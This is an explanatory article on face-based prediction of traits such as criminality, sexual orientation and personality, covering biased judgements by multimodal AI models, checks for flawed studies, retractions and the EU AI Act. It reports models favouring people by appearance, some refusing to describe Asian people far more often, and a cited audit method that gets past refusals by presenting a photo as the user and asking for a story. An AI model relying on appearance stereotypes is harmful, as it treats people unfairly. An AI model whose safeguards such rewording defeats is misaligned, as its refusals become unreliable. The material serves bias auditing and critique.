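Lehr and colleagues count anything above 4 as a large effect. They had thought reasoning might help the newer models override a well-known human error, but all three relied on faces more than GPT-4o did when making these decisions. The competent-looking faces also tend to look more masculine, so a model could favour men this way without stating a preference for them.

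In these experiments, the models had only two faces to go on and were instructed to trust their instincts if unsure, so a model that followed the instructions could avoid relying on appearance only by choosing at random. A real employer would also supply a CV, and these trials don't show how much a face would matter alongside one. But the models almost always chose a university president from two portraits, when a careful assistant could have declined.

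Lehr and colleagues also suggest that the models exaggerate the human bias. From people's ratings of the same faces, they estimate that a person would choose the expected face about 63 percent of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 88 percent of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because people disagree with one another. If 63 of every 100 people think face A looks more competent, a model that has learned only the majority view will choose A every time. Its choices are more uniform than the public's, but no single judgement is more extreme. That uniformity could still do more harm, because a candidate whom one interviewer dislikes can try another, while every employer using the same model gets much the same answer.

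To test whether GPT-4o had memorised these faces from published psychology papers, Lehr and colleagues asked it to identify them. It identified them as computer-generated but did not identify their source. It also distinguished less reliably between similar faces, which would be unexpected if it had memorised each picture. In another experiment, they showed it pictures of rhesus macaques that people had rated as nice or mean, and it chose the nice-looking monkey as more trustworthy in 66 percent of 150 trials. Those trials reused only ten monkeys, so the result is suggestive at best. Lehr and colleagues think the models most likely learned the bias from written descriptions of people, which fits what Wolfe and colleagues found with captions.

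Models also judge people in video. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 27 models rate the personalities of people in 15-second clips and then answer questions about what those people had done, such as when an expression changed. When the models' ratings were correct, they failed the questions about behaviour about half the time, although the best commercial models failed about 15 percent of the time. A rating counted as correct if it matched the scores that crowd workers gave after watching the clips, so even a model that passed both parts had only reproduced strangers' impressions.

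### Clothes, glasses and hairlines

Lehr and colleagues changed the shape of the face, whereas Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, changed things a person can put on, take off or restyle, along with a few features such as acne. They generated 500 faces and made about 50 versions of each, adding glasses, a beard, a tattoo or different clothes one at a time. For each picture, six models with freely available weights chose one word from each of 25 pairs, such as "wealthy" or "poor". The researchers measured how much each change raised or lowered the share of favourable answers.

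About 15 visual cues accounted for nearly 80 percent of the total shift. The final analysis covered only 34 cues, and any 15 would account for 44 percent if all had equal effects, so the effects were concentrated, but less so than the study's subtitle, "A Few Human Visual Cues Drive Most Social Biases in MLLMs", implies. Clothes had the largest effect, followed by facial hair, make-up and glasses. Worn-out clothes lowered the ratings more than business clothes raised them. Some of the effect of clothes may come from the framing, because the clothing pictures showed the whole body while the others showed only the head and shoulders.

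The cues had the most influence on judgements about style and wealth, and barely changed ratings of honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness. This does not contradict the results with GPT-4o, because Kolli and colleagues did not change the shape of the face and tested different models. A tie may raise a model's rating of a man's wealth without raising its rating of his honesty, while a change to his jaw or brow could affect the honesty rating.

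Newer models can rely less on appearance than older ones. Kolli and colleagues compared two generations of Google's Gemma models and found that the newer one's judgements of personality shifted up to 58 percent less, and its judgements of wealth and style 42 percent less.

Real photographs give similar results. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) applied a beauty filter to portraits of 462 people, all in identical clothes and with neutral expressions. Seven openly available models then judged both versions. On average, the filter changed the answers by a statistically significant amount in 86 percent of 91 scenarios. That figure measures how widespread the effect was rather than how large. The design is strong because the same person appears in both pictures and only the filter differs.

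*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) tests which facial features models associate with the word "criminal". Each run started with a random computer-generated face controlled by ten sliders, such as one for smiling and one for glasses. The program moved one slider, showed the model the old and new faces, and kept the one the model chose as the better fit for the word. It then moved the next slider, and so on for 2,000 rounds. The researchers did ten runs for each word and model. If a slider had no effect on a model's choices, it would spend as much time above its midpoint of 0.5 as below it.

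The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. For "criminal", all four moved the slider for femininity below the midpoint, and three moved the slider for masculinity and a receding hairline above it. Gemini's typical setting on the latter was the highest, at 0.87. Smiling was the strongest cue for "trustworthy", and glasses for "intelligent". All four models also moved the slider for an East Asian appearance below the midpoint for "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking".

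The link between masculinity and crime partly reflects a real difference, since most convicts are men, but a receding hairline is not evidence of criminality. Software named the sliders, and some of them combine several features, so the hairline result may really reflect sex or age. Cherep and colleagues also caution that they measured the models together with the program that drew the faces. When they asked the same models to rate pictures directly, the preferences were much weaker, so an auditor who only asked for ratings could have missed them.

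### Refusing to guess who is gay, but agreeing to draw it

Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, showed 150 computer-generated faces to two image models, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused, usually with the explanation that a photograph cannot show sexual orientation. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, the Google model refused 92 percent of the time and the OpenAI model 91 percent.

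Datta and colleagues had already asked the same models to alter faces. Each request named an ethnicity and an orientation, for example to make the person "look Hispanic and gay". In a trial run, the models had added rainbow pins or a romantic partner, so the final requests ruled out flags, symbols and extra people. The researchers made eight requests for each of 1,002 generated faces. The Google model refused 5 of the 8,016 requests. The OpenAI model refused about 24 percent, more often for "gay" than for "straight". It sometimes refused a request on one attempt and carried it out on another.

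They also trained ordinary image classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83 to 84 percent of the time on the Google model's pictures and 87 to 88 percent on the OpenAI model's. The classifiers did no better than guessing when the task was to separate two random halves of the same set.

The people in these generated pictures have no sexual orientation, and each label records only which word the request contained. Yet the classifiers were more accurate than Wang and Kosinski's, whose AUC of 0.81 from one photograph corresponds to about 73 percent correct when the two groups are the same size. High accuracy can therefore come entirely from a shared stereotype of what gay people look like. Wang and Kosinski's labels came from real people, so this doesn't prove that their classifier learned a stereotype, but its accuracy alone could not show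 that they had found anything about biology.

Cropping the pictures to the face left the accuracy at 85 percent, so the background was not responsible. Expression contributed, because the OpenAI model gave the "gay" versions wider and more open mouths. Among pictures with a middling degree of mouth opening, accuracy fell to 72 percent. Datta and colleagues treat those pictures as neutral, but they did not hold the width of the mouth constant, so closed-mouth smiles could account for some of the remaining accuracy. Hair also mattered, especially in pictures of women. People can change most of these features, as they can many of the cues in the dating photographs.

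### The same test with criminal records

Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment with requests to make a person look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. They also tested Qwen, a model with freely available weights, which refused none of the requests. The table shows how often a classifier could tell the two kinds of picture apart.

| Request | Google model | OpenAI model | Qwen |
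|---|---|---|---|
| With or without a criminal record, first wording | 83% | 97% | 54% |
| The same, with mugshots and text forbidden | 77% | 86% | not reported |
| A thriller character with a criminal record, or an innocent one | 71% | 87% | 61% |

The 97 percent accuracy in the first row was an artefact. Datta and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that the OpenAI model had added police backgrounds and booking placards to the "criminal" ones, so a classifier could identify them by the placard alone. Hashemi and Hall had reported the same accuracy with real mugshots, but the giveaways in their photographs were much harder to see.

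Forbidding mugshots lowered the accuracy, but not to chance, so the Google and OpenAI models probably also changed the face, hair or clothes to suggest criminality. The thriller request did not forbid placards, which makes its results harder to interpret. Qwen's pictures of criminals and innocent people barely differed, although a classifier could separate its "gay" and "straight" pictures with up to 90 percent accuracy. A model can evidently have a strong visual stereotype of one group and hardly any of another.

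The wording also strongly affected how often the models refused. With the first wording, the OpenAI model refused 79 percent of requests to make a person look Black with a criminal record, and 17 percent of requests to make them look Black without one. With the later wordings, both commercial models complied more than 97 percent of the time.

### What refusals can hide

Refusals are useful because an official who asks a chatbot whether a man is gay and gets no answer has one less excuse to arrest him. But a model that refuses may still associate a person's appearance with being gay. In one reply that Datta and colleagues collected, a model declined to judge two people's orientation but remarked that one of them "exhibits some features often associated with the LGBTQ community". The researchers also had the models write short character sketches of people in the altered pictures, using prompts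 that didn't mention how the pictures had been made. In these sketches, people in the "gay" pictures more often worked in fashion or theatre, and those in the "straight" ones more often played football.

Refusals also make the models harder to audit. Wolfe and colleagues studied CLIP partly because OpenAI had disabled facial analysis in GPT-4, over concerns that the model would comment on people's gender or emotional state in an app for blind users. Gulati and colleagues also left out GPT-4, mainly because the owners of their photographs did not let them send the pictures to outside companies, but also because GPT-4's safeguards often blocked questions about a single face. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way round the refusals. The researchers presented each photograph as a picture of the user and asked for something unrelated,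 such as a story, rather than asking about the person shown. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often refused the questions in standard bias tests but never refused these requests. In the stories that GPT-4o wrote, some jobs and fields of study went disproportionately to one gender.

Some models also refuse to describe people from some groups more often than others. *VISTA* (2026) reports refusal rates for six models. Four refused at most about 2 percent of the time for any group. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 65 percent of Asian people and 49 percent of Middle Eastern people, and an older Qwen model refused for 51 percent of Asian people and 35 percent of Black people. A blind user who asked either of these two models to describe a friend would get less help if the friend were Asian.

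OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests, and a company can change its safeguards without announcing it. Datta and colleagues ran their main experiments between December 2025 and early January 2026, and informal repeats up to the end of August gave similar results. But products from the same company can behave differently. In March 2026, OpenAI's web chatbot refused requests to alter a face in this way, while Google's still complied. OpenAI's image model had carried out most such requests when the researchers sent them to it directly.

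## How can a reviewer tell whether a prediction study of this kind is sound?

A reviewer can find most of the faults by asking what the labels record and where the photographs came from before looking at the model. Calling Bullshit criticised Wu and Zhang's paper without going into the algorithms, on the grounds that the training data are more often at fault and that a non-specialist can check them. This order makes sense because a better model can't fix a study that uses the wrong label.

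| Check | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| State what the label records and who assigned it | A label that stands for something else, such as an arrest used as proof of a crime |
| Compare the image sources across labels | Source confounding |
| Train a model on the background, a blurred picture or other content without a face | A score that doesn't depend on the face |
| Test within one source, then on an outside dataset | A classifier that recognises the collection, or works only on it |
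| Match the groups on class, age and expression | Confounds that a shared source leaves in place |
| Fix the analysis in advance | A good score found by trying many versions |
| Compare the claim with the evidence | A conclusion about character or causes drawn from a correlation |

### What the label records

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns ideas from measurement theory into questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate and its data are suitable. A study of old paintings shows why reviewers should ask these questions first.

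In *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe using machine learning* (2020), Safra, Chevallier and colleagues built a program that rates how trustworthy a face looks and ran it on European portraits from 1500 to 2000. The ratings rose over that period, and the researchers wrote in the original abstract that trustworthiness in portraits had increased alongside the decline of violence and the rise of democratic values. But the program had learned from computer-generated faces designed to look more or less trustworthy, so its ratings estimate how people today would judge a face.

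Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, objected that a sitter who looks trustworthy may not behave that way, and that few people could afford a portrait. They added that the program used by Safra's team was weak even at copying human judgements, since its ratings of real faces had a correlation of only 0.22 with people's ratings. Safra's team had reported no main statistical test of the link between trustworthiness ratings and violence. The link with democracy was not significant in one collection of portraits, and in the other it was no longer significant after adjustment for the passage of time.

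In their *Author Correction*, Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2022) changed "trustworthiness" to "perceived trustworthiness" throughout, dropped violence and democracy from the abstract and described the increase as small. They argued that a low correlation was expected because the computer-generated faces lacked hair and skin texture, which people use when they judge real faces. This explains why the correlation is weak but does not make it stronger.

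The corrected claim is much easier to defend. In *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust*, Guillou, Safra and Baumard (2023) treat a portrait as a record of the impression a sitter wanted to make. They also assembled a database of 966 European sovereigns, so that sitters had the same social position in every century. This addresses the objection about who could afford a painter, but a king's wish to look trustworthy is still only indirect evidence of how much his subjects trusted one another.

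### A classifier that sees only the source

Suppose a study has 500 photographs for each label. Source A supplied 90 percent of the photographs with label 1, and source B supplied 90 percent of those with label 0. A model that can recognise only the source will give label 1 to everything from A and label 0 to everything from B.

| | Label 1 | Label 0 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 450 | 50 | Always 1 |
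| Source B | 50 | 450 | Always 0 |

The model is right about 900 of the 1,000 photographs, or 90 percent, and cross-validation gives about the same figure. Within source A, however, the model gets every label-1 photograph right and every label-0 photograph wrong:

balanced accuracy within A = (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%

The result for B is the same. A reviewer has to ask for balanced accuracy or AUC, because plain accuracy within source A is still 450 out of 500, or 90 percent.

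If the images for each label come from a different source, no source contains both labels, and nobody can test whether a model tells them apart within a single source. Bowyer and colleagues therefore propose that journals reject any paper that predicts labels from images if the data for the different labels are "100% correlated to different sources". This rule would have excluded both of the best-known criminality studies, and an editor can apply it by reading the description of the data.

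The rule is a good minimum, but the example above would pass it. So would Leuner's replication, although 91 percent of its downloaded photographs of gay users came from sites for gay people, and none of those of straight users did. On photographs in those proportions, a program given only the website would have an AUC of ½ + 0.91/2, or about 0.95. Leuner's classifiers scored far lower, so they can't have made full use of the website, but the rule wouldn't have revealed the problem. A team whose training data break the rule could still support its claim by testing on new photographs in which both labels come from the same source.

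### Kinship without families

In the kinship datasets described earlier, researchers had cropped relatives' faces from the same picture. Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, tested how well a program could do by detecting the shared photograph alone, an unusually clean version of the check on non-face content. They searched the web for phrases such as "business meeting" and "school students", collected 24,827 group photographs of people who were unlikely to be related, and trained a network to tell whether two faces came from the same picture. The network had almost no chance to learn what relatives look like. Dawson and colleagues then used it, without retraining, to decide who was related in five kinship datasets.

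| Dataset | Same-photo detector | Average published method | Best published method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 82.0% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| TSKinFace | 88.6% | 85.7% | 93.4% | 79.5% |
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 78.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 79.2% | 94.4% | 67.2% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | 67.2% | 74.9% | not reported |

On two of the datasets, a program given no information about family relationships beat the average kinship program. Both that program and the published methods did poorly on Families in the Wild, where the shared-photo clue was weak. This suggests that kinship is harder to detect than the older scores implied.

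Dawson and colleagues conclude that existing models probably explain only a small part of kinship. That is likely true for KinFaceW-II, but the table can't prove it, just as the blurred dating photographs couldn't show what the full classifier had used.

### X-rays that give away the hospital

Medical researchers have tested models within and across data sources more thoroughly than anyone working on faces. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0 percent in Indiana. A separate network correctly identified an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9 percent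 of the time.

The hospital was therefore a very good clue to the diagnosis. In the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data, about 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, as did about 20 percent of those without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with no attention to their lungs, should give an AUC of:

½ + (0.91 − 0.20)/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 on their test set, in a comparison they added after outside reviewers had seen the analysis. This may be the most useful number in the paper. The full network, trained on both hospitals, scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

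Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. The researchers' next experiment is more convincing, because they drew sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on patients from those two hospitals but not on patients from Indiana, because the extra accuracy came from recognising the hospital.

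Testing within one hospital isn't enough either. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes models that rely on confounders within a single hospital system, and a way to train a network to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The direction can be a clue to how sick a patient is, because staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed. A network trained to ignore it did better on patients from another hospital. Photographs from a single dating site have the same problem, since their styles can vary.

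### Matching people, and deciding the analysis first

Bowyer and colleagues suggest that researchers who still believe in a criminality detector crop pairs of people from the same group photograph, such as a picture of a sports team, band or political group. One person in each pair would have a criminal record, and the other would be the person without a record who looked most like them. The camera, lighting and file format would then be identical, and two teammates are probably closer in age and class than a wanted man and an estate agent.

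Their other suggestion, comparing identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, matches people even more closely on age and childhood. But a study that compared one twin's mugshot with the other's holiday photo would repeat the original mistake of taking the two groups' pictures from different sources.

Even a program that succeeded under both designs could be relying on facial expression, which neither controls. The label would still be a criminal record, which depends on whom the police suspect as well as on who commits crimes. The study would also need to show whether the difference in appearance came before the offence or after time in prison. A result from matched pairs, in which exactly one person has a record, is little help in estimating how many innocent people the program would flag in a crowd.

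Bowyer and colleagues also warn that a team can spoil a good design by adjusting its training until the test score rises. Suppose the team tries 20 unrelated classifiers, all useless, on 200 test photographs with equal numbers of each label. Each score will typically differ from 50 percent by about 3.5 points, and the best of the 20 will usually reach about 57 percent, which can count as a finding in this field. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that someone else hold the test photographs and limit how often a team may submit a program.

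Publishing a plan before the work starts serves the same purpose. Zech and colleagues state that they had no such plan. Unplanned analyses can be valuable, as their hospital-only comparison was, but readers need to know which analyses were unplanned.

### Personality and pay from graduates' photographs

A study of business graduates is a harder test of the checks, because it avoids the crudest mistakes. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to score the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people with American MBAs on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), then compared the scores with the graduates' careers. After adjusting for race, age, attractiveness, business school and several features of the photograph, they found that the fifth of men with the most "desirable"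 scores earned 4.3 percent more in their first job than the bottom fifth, and that the gap for women was 4.7 percent.

The labels are the weakest part, because the researchers observed neither personality nor pay. The graduates took no personality tests, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* points out. Their personality scores come from an algorithm that Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) trained on volunteers' photographs and questionnaire answers, as described in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*. The algorithm's scores correlated with those answers at 0.24 on average. Kachur and colleagues calculate that, at this level, the algorithm correctly identifies which of two people ranks higher on a trait 58 percent of the time. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.06, so roughly 94 percent of the variation in the scores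 is unrelated to the volunteers' answers. Grooming, health or family background could account for some of that variation, and any of them could be related to pay.

Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, estimated the pay figures from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two graduates who match on all of these get much the same figure, whatever their employers actually paid them, so the pay result is about which jobs people hold. The findings on school rank and time spent in a job avoid this problem, because people list their schools and employment dates on their profiles.

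Many of the photographs must also date from after the first job whose pay they supposedly predict, because the men finished their MBAs at about 30 on average, while software estimated their age in the photographs at about 34. Pay could therefore have affected how the men looked in the photographs, since men with well-paid jobs can afford better haircuts and photographers.

The study handles image sources well. All the main photographs come from one website, and the researchers adjusted for blur, glasses, smiling and signs of digital editing. However, they didn't cover the faces to see how well the rest of the picture predicted careers. That check would need a separate model, because the algorithm rejects pictures without a face.

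The researchers found 273 people with both a LinkedIn photograph and an older one from a business-school directory, taken eight years earlier on average. A one-point difference in the score from the directory photograph was associated with a difference of 0.57 to 0.69 points in the score from the LinkedIn photograph, depending on the trait. This is good evidence that the algorithm picks up something lasting about a person or how they present themselves, though not necessarily personality.

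Guenzel and colleagues also report slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 when they force the fitted line through zero, which sounds like near-perfect agreement. It isn't. The scores average about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so two completely unrelated sets of scores would give a slope of about:

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.96

Matching removes only some of the confounding. Without the adjustments for race, age, school and other factors, the pay gaps were 8.4 percent for men and 11.8 percent for women, so the measured confounds account for about half of the men's gap and more than half of the women's. The researchers had no data on the graduates' parents, whose money could affect both the graduates' teeth and their careers. But adjusting for school may also remove some of the real effect of personality, if conscientious people get into better schools.

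Employers also see faces, and their prejudice in favour of competent-looking executives could produce a link between face scores and jobs here. Adjusting for attractiveness accounts for only part of this prejudice.

"Desirable" needs care as well. Guenzel and colleagues weighted the five traits by how strongly each went with pay in the same data, so the top fifth will out-earn the bottom fifth even if the scores are random. With n people, and pay whose logarithm has a standard deviation of about 0.5 (a rough figure from the published quartiles), the gap to expect from chance is:

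2.8 × 0.5 × √(5/n)

Chance alone would produce a gap of about 1 percent for the 70,593 men and about 2 percent for the 26,316 women, so it doesn't explain the main result. It could explain much more in the smaller sample of about 1,100 people with LinkedIn profiles, which the researchers used to rule out academic ability as an explanation. If half of that sample were women, chance alone would produce a gap of about 13 percent for them, and the reported gap was about 16 percent.

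The face scores therefore have a real but small connection with the graduates' careers. The researchers argue that this connection reflects personality, partly because conscientiousness and extraversion are also associated with job performance in questionnaire studies. That gives their argument some support, but prejudice, class and self-presentation could also explain the connection. Their conclusion that the results show a "critical role of non-cognitive skills" goes beyond the evidence. The abstract of the newer version, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, still describes people as choosing occupations that value "their personality traits", although the study measured those traits only through photographs.

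### When a prediction becomes a decision

Guenzel and colleagues say they do not recommend using face scores for hiring, and call the practice statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". An employer might use the scores anyway, and a sound study would not be enough to justify that use. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 documents and studied eight closely, including HireVue's hiring platform, a tool for bail decisions and one for investigating families.

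"Against Predictive Optimization" lists seven recurring flaws in systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them, including poor proxies and training data that don't match the people a system is used on. Another flaw is that the decision can change the outcome. A court may correctly predict that a defendant is likely to reoffend and set a high bail, but there is evidence that higher bail makes reoffending more likely. Developers' performance figures also often don't hold up in later tests. The health-technology company Epic advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a later study measured 0.63. People also need a way to contest decisions. A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data that they couldn't challenge.

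Hiring by face would have most of these flaws. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done, so wrong rejections go unnoticed. Applicants could edit their photographs once they knew about the scores, as Guenzel and colleagues expect. It is hard to see how an applicant could appeal against a low conscientiousness score that a network had derived from their face.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers must show how they avoid the flaws. That default is plainly right for hiring by face, where the underlying personality score ranks two people correctly 58 percent of the time. It is more debatable as a general rule, because interviewers and judges also make poor predictions that are hard to contest, and a flawed program could still be better than the people it replaces. A developer who argues this should have to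 test the program against those people's decisions on the same cases.

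## How have journals, companies and lawmakers responded?

Journals have withdrawn some of this work, though the best-known retraction was over a missing ethics approval, not the evidence. Companies and app makers still offer to read character from faces. The European Union has gone furthest, and since February 2025 it has banned inferring sexual orientation from biometric data, such as facial measurements, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling.

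### Retractions and a rejected paper

Hashemi and Hall both agreed to the two-sentence retraction note for the 97 percent mugshot study. One of them told Bowyer and colleagues about the retraction while that team's critique was still under review. The only stated ground was the missing ethics approval, so another team could get approval and repeat the same design without conflicting with the note.

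Springer Nature gave a better reason for retracting work in a later case. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, posted more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces on Kaggle, a site for sharing machine-learning data. He had labelled half of them as showing autistic children, and said he had downloaded the pictures from websites about autism. Dozens of teams trained neural networks on them. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, the publisher decided that the data were unreliable and that nobody had obtained consent or ethical approval. It planned to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, and to remove the text of all but one.

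The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who called the dataset "absolute bonkers", pointed out that nobody can confirm a diagnosis without knowing who the children are. A reviewer could have found this problem by reading the description of the data. Yet The Transmitter counted at least 90 publications that cite some version of the dataset, 25 of them in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Springer Nature noticed the problem only when it investigated two suspect papers, one of which a computer scientist had reported because its strange phrasing suggested machine-written text. It then did more than most publishers do by searching its catalogue for more such papers and warning other publishers.

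Harrisburg University's paper was never published. In early May 2020 the university announced software that it said could identify "criminals" with 80 percent accuracy, then took the announcement down after criticism. Nathaniel Ashby, one of the researchers, said a new release would address the concerns. The university then issued a second release, which VentureBeat reported was identical to the first in *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*. The university later removed that one too, telling the BBC it had done so "at the request of the faculty involved".

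On 23 June a group of researchers calling itself the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter to Springer, as Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research* reported. More than 1,000 people signed it within days, and ZME Science later put the number above 1,700. The letter made three demands:

1. Springer should withdraw its offer to publish the paper and explain how it had evaluated it.
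2. Springer should condemn the use of criminal-justice statistics to predict criminality, and admit that it had encouraged such work in the past.
3. All publishers should refuse similar studies in future.

Springer's series editor decided to reject the paper on 16 June and told the researchers on 22 June, the day before the letter came out, according to Springer's statement to VentureBeat. Early reports presented the rejection as a response to the letter, but if those dates are right, peer review had already stopped the paper. Springer kept the reviewers' reasons confidential, so outsiders don't know whether they objected to the data, the ethics or something else. The signatories said they would keep pressing their other two demands, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020).

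### Should journals publish such work?

In its letter, the coalition objected mainly to the data, arguing that police and courts treat people of colour more harshly at every stage, so a program trained on their records will learn the same pattern. It said that publication by a major publisher would therefore be a significant step towards the "legitimation and application" of debunked research (quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*). Chelsea Barabas, who helped write the letter, told MIT Technology Review that race science keeps coming back "because publishers publish it".

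A strong argument against publishing the Harrisburg paper is that peer review would have helped the team find partners to turn its software into a police tool. Retracting a paper doesn't fully undo the damage. Alshahrani and colleagues reported the 97 percent figure in their own paper four years after Hashemi and Hall had withdrawn the paper it came from.

The third demand, a ban on "similar studies", is harder to defend. Bowyer and colleagues could show what was wrong with the mugshot study because Hashemi and Hall had published a description of their images, down to the file format. Nobody can check Harrisburg's 80 percent figure in the same way, because that study was not published. A ban might also have kept out Royer's experiment, which used photographs from a single source and ended with a warning against using the findings in court. If journals had applied the same rule to sexual orientation,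 they would have had to reject Dawei Wang's replication, which is some of the best evidence that a classifier can predict the label without using the face.

Wang and Kosinski defended publishing their study as a way to warn people. They told large LGBTQ organisations about it before it appeared, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*. Their journal had already accepted the paper when the row broke out in September 2017. It reviewed the ethics again, then published the paper.

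The defence is partly reasonable. They had built no new tool, so withholding the paper would not have kept the method from anyone who wanted it. But a warning didn't need a theory about hormones in the womb or the claim that faces hold more information than people can perceive. Those additions made the technology sound more powerful than the evidence allowed. The McGill Office for Science and Society argues that a face-reading system need not be accurate to cause harm, because it "just has to look like it works". If that is right, a warning that overstates the accuracy can also promote the technology.

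Journals could avoid much of this argument by judging the data instead of the topic. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, thinks the retracted autism papers were worthless but the question behind them was legitimate. A fetus's face and brain develop at around the same time, so unusual brain development might also affect the face. Testing this would require a large set of carefully controlled photographs, taken with consent, of children with and without a clinical diagnosis of autism. Alvares and Bishop both say that a face can't be used to diagnose autism, and a well-run study of average differences wouldn't make that possible.

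### Terrorists, poker players and a bear

Faception, an Israeli start-up, said its software could tell from a face whether a person was likely to be a terrorist, a paedophile, a professional poker player or a "brand promoter", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's summary of a *Washington Post* report. It also offered to identify people with a high IQ. The company justified these claims by citing ancient Chinese face mapping and epigenetics, the study of chemical changes that switch genes on and off, but neither gives any reason to expect terrorists to look alike.

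Even an implausibly good terrorist detector would be nearly useless at an airport. Suppose 10 of an airport's 10 million annual passengers were terrorists, and the detector caught 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of everyone else. Each year it would flag 9 terrorists and about 100,000 innocent people. Customers would also struggle to discover that the product didn't work, because most airports will never have a known terrorist to test it on.

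The McGill Office for Science and Society criticises HireVue, the video-interview company, for analysing applicants' faces and reporting the results to employers. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces, so that criticism is out of date. In the week of 8 June 2020, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all ended or partly suspended their face-recognition products in response to protests about the policing of minorities. Those products identify people, which need not involve guessing their character.

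Consumer apps make gentler claims. The McGill article describes a test of a free one, in which the writer submitted a photograph of himself with a neutral expression. The app classified him as a bear, a "watchful, steady guardian", linked his square jaw to long-term commitment, and compared his face to Dwight Eisenhower's. He then submitted a photograph in which he smiled, with the same clothes, background and lighting. The app classified him as a horse and changed his temperament from "choleric-melancholic" to "sanguine-phlegmatic", but still compared him to Eisenhower.

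One man's test of one app proves little about other apps, but it does show that this one makes mistakes. The app gave different answers for two photographs of the same person, whose lasting character can't have changed between them, so at least one answer was wrong. It therefore fails even as physiognomy, which Lichtenberg defined as excluding passing expressions. The app also described a photograph of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet as a bull, "the immovable anchor of authority", and the author wondered whether it was responding to the uniform.

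### The EU ban on predicting crime

The EU's AI Act has two bans that apply directly to these classifiers. One, Article 5(1)(d), forbids companies and authorities from selling or using an AI system that predicts a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing what they are like. The Act's reasoning is that the authorities should judge people by what they do.

Scoring a man's photograph for criminality easily fits the Act's definition of profiling, which comes from EU data-protection law and covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour or reliability. In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), the European Commission adds that building a profile from past offenders and applying it to a particular individual counts as profiling.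 A police force using Wu and Zhang's classifier would be doing exactly this. The guidelines give several examples of this ban, though none involves faces. One is a system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, and another scores children partly on the risk levels of their siblings and friends.

A seller might try to avoid the ban by arguing that the software detects who *is* a criminal and makes no prediction. Harrisburg's press release did say "is a criminal", and under the guidelines the ban concerns crimes that people have not yet committed or are about to commit. A judge would probably reject this argument if the police were using the software to prevent crime. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

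The word "solely" creates a smaller loophole than it appears to. The Commission says any other element must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force can't avoid the ban by adding a suspect's postcode to the face score.

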